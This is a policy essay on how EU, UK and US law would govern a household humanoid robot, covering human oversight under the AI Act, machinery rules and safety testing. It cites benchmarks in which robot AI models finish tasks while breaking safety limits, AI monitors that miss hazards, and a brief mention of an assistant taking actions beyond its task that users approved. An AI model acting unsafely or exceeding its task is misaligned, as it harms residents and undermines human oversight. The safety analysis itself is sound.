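Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

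In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed when and how the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act apply. The duties for high-risk AI in products will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Those for other high-risk uses, such as hiring, will start on 2 December 2027. The omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes this as a reorganisation of the duties and warns that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

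Human oversight is harder to arrange in a home than in a factory. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, but exempts private users from this duty. A resident with no training may be the only person present. Participants in Yan's experiment approved many actions that went beyond their assistant's task, so a home robot should be safe even when its overseer is careless.

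### One home robot under three laws

Suppose a company launches a 70-kilogram, two-legged robot in March 2027 that tidies rooms and carries dishes. A neural network stops its arms when a person comes too close. The company must first find out whether the law treats the robot as machinery. Article 2(2)(p) excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment laws. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, and the company could argue that a machine sold for housework is a household appliance.

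| Duty | If the robot is machinery | If it is a household appliance |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, supervision and limits on learning | Machinery Regulation, from launch | General electrical and radio safety rules |
| Security updates | Cyber Resilience Act, for robots sold from 11 December 2027 | The same |
| Human oversight of the AI | New Annex III requirements, by 2 August 2028, if the AI is high-risk | Article 14 directly, from 2 August 2028, if the AI is high-risk |

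The same robot would then need an emergency stop in a hotel but might not need one in a family's kitchen, where people are less prepared for it. The EU should make clear that a robot able to injure someone with its weight or arms is machinery wherever it is sold. The exclusion already has an exception for electrically operated furniture, so the regulation probably covers a bed that lifts its sleeper, such as Eight Sleep's. The bed would then also have to meet the rule that a lost network connection must not create a hazard.

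If the robot is machinery, the maker's duties may also depend on whether its neural network keeps learning in the home. Annex I, Part A, requires outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A network that keeps learning clearly qualifies, but one that the maker trained in advance and then froze may not, and Article 3 does not define "self-evolving". AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component, or is itself the product, and the law requires an outside assessment. A frozen network could therefore be exempt from both the outside assessment and the oversight duties for high-risk AI, although it can fail to detect a child just as a learning network can. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

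The dates leave another gap, because the robot goes on sale about 17 months before the new AI requirements have to apply. If the robot falls under the AI Act directly, the gap could last much longer. A maker that has lawfully sold one robot of a model before August 2028 may keep selling that model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter because it covers every robot sold from December 2027, even if the model is older.

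All three laws deal with cybersecurity, so the maker may have to document the same protection against hackers more than once. The omnibus confirms that a product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity rules where the two laws' requirements overlap. Reporting duties can overlap too. If a hacker makes the robot's arm strike a resident, the Cyber Resilience Act requires a warning within 24 hours, and the new machinery requirements must also cover the reporting of serious AI incidents. If the arm strikes someone because the network miscalculated a distance, there is no security flaw to report, so until the new machinery requirements apply, the maker's duty to report would depend on general product-safety law.

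### Britain and the United States

British law sets fewer requirements for connected products. Since April 2024, makers of consumer devices have had to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates, but that period can be short. Machinery law in Great Britain still follows the EU's 2006 directive, which did not specifically cover self-learning machines. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on the omnibus indicates that Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit trade arrangement.

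The United States has no general federal law that requires home robots to have an emergency stop or security updates. California requires "reasonable" security features in connected devices, and the federal cybersecurity label for consumer products is voluntary. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous robot, but usually only after it is on sale. An American maker can therefore reach the market faster, while buyers bear more of the risk of an untested design.

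### Robots that finish a task unsafely

Before the robot goes on sale in Europe, its maker must show that it meets the requirements. A test that counts only completed tasks would miss much of the danger. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Eighteen models each performed 800 trials with a simulated robot arm at a table. Fifteen completed more than 90% of their tasks but broke at least one safety limit in 18 to 28% of all trials. For nine models tested in a simulated kitchen, 38 to 56% of successful trials were unsafe.

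The limits included a contact force of 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kilograms, and a 15-degree tilt for objects that might spill. Moving a bystander object by more than five millimetres also counted, so some violations would be harmless in a real home. But many went well past the limits. The researchers scored the worst violation in each trial from 0 at the limit to 1 at a severe level, usually twice the limit. The safest model's figures imply an average of about 0.58 across its unsafe trials, although any contact between the robot's own parts automatically scored 1.

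The results show that a high success rate is poor evidence of safety, but not that a fifth of household tasks would injure someone. The simulations contained no people, and the researchers state that their limits are not certification thresholds.

More capable models may be somewhat safer. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another simulated test, 12.5% of the strongest model's successes were unsafe, compared with 37.5% of the weakest model's. But Fan and colleagues found that one model completed 24.8 percentage points more tasks than an older one but was less safe. Training aimed directly at safety raised one model's share of safe trials from 85.0% to 90.8% on one set of tasks.

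A conformity test should measure force, speed and tilt throughout each task, and use instrumented dummies to represent people. To show with 95% confidence that a serious violation happens less than once in 1,000 tasks, a laboratory needs to run about 3,000 tasks without one, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

The laboratory cannot yet leave the judging to AI. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 AI judges that decided from images whether a robot had succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Force sensors are more reliable than AI judges for measuring how hard a robot hits something.

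The neural network that stops the arms needs its own test. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested current vision-language models on 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household robots in dangerous situations. The models often missed important objects and had trouble judging when a danger would arise. The paper's own monitor checks only one image a second while it detects no danger. An arm moving at one metre a second could travel a metre between images, so the robot also needs a simple proximity sensor that reacts much faster. Every video showed a hazard, so the detection rate alone does not measure how often a monitor would stop a robot needlessly. Unnecessary stops could make a two-legged robot fall.

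### Objections about cost and delay

Industry's main objections are that the laws duplicate each other and that makers must comply before there are standards to follow. The EU has largely accepted both objections, acknowledging in the omnibus that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps" and that late standards and late appointments of national authorities could significantly increase costs. Makers usually rely on harmonised standards because a product that follows them is presumed to meet the law. Until these exist for the Machinery Regulation, makers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the latest science, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

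One reply is that the AI Act covers risks that ordinary machinery rules may miss, such as unpredictable model behaviour. According to the omnibus, the Act already lets makers include AI risks in the risk and quality systems they use for other laws. Makers could therefore have avoided some duplicate paperwork without a delay. The delay also has a drawback, since robots sold before August 2028 can remain in homes for years.

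Testing is a much heavier burden for small companies. If a laboratory charged €200 an hour, the 250-hour test above would cost €50,000. That would add €50 to the price of each robot for a company that sells 1,000, but €2,500 for one that sells 20. A company that updated its software every month and had to repeat the test each time would pay €600,000 a year.

Makers can avoid most of those repeat tests by separating the software that performs tasks from the software and hardware that stop the robot and limit its force and speed. An update that changes how the robot folds laundry would then need only a short check that the limits still hold, while a change to the limits would require the full test. Public funding for test laboratories could help small companies with the first assessment.

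The case for delay is strongest for detailed documentation that depends on unfinished standards, and much weaker for an emergency stop, which the Machinery Regulation requires for most machinery from January 2027. A maker that cannot yet show how its robot stops safely next to a child should not sell it to families.
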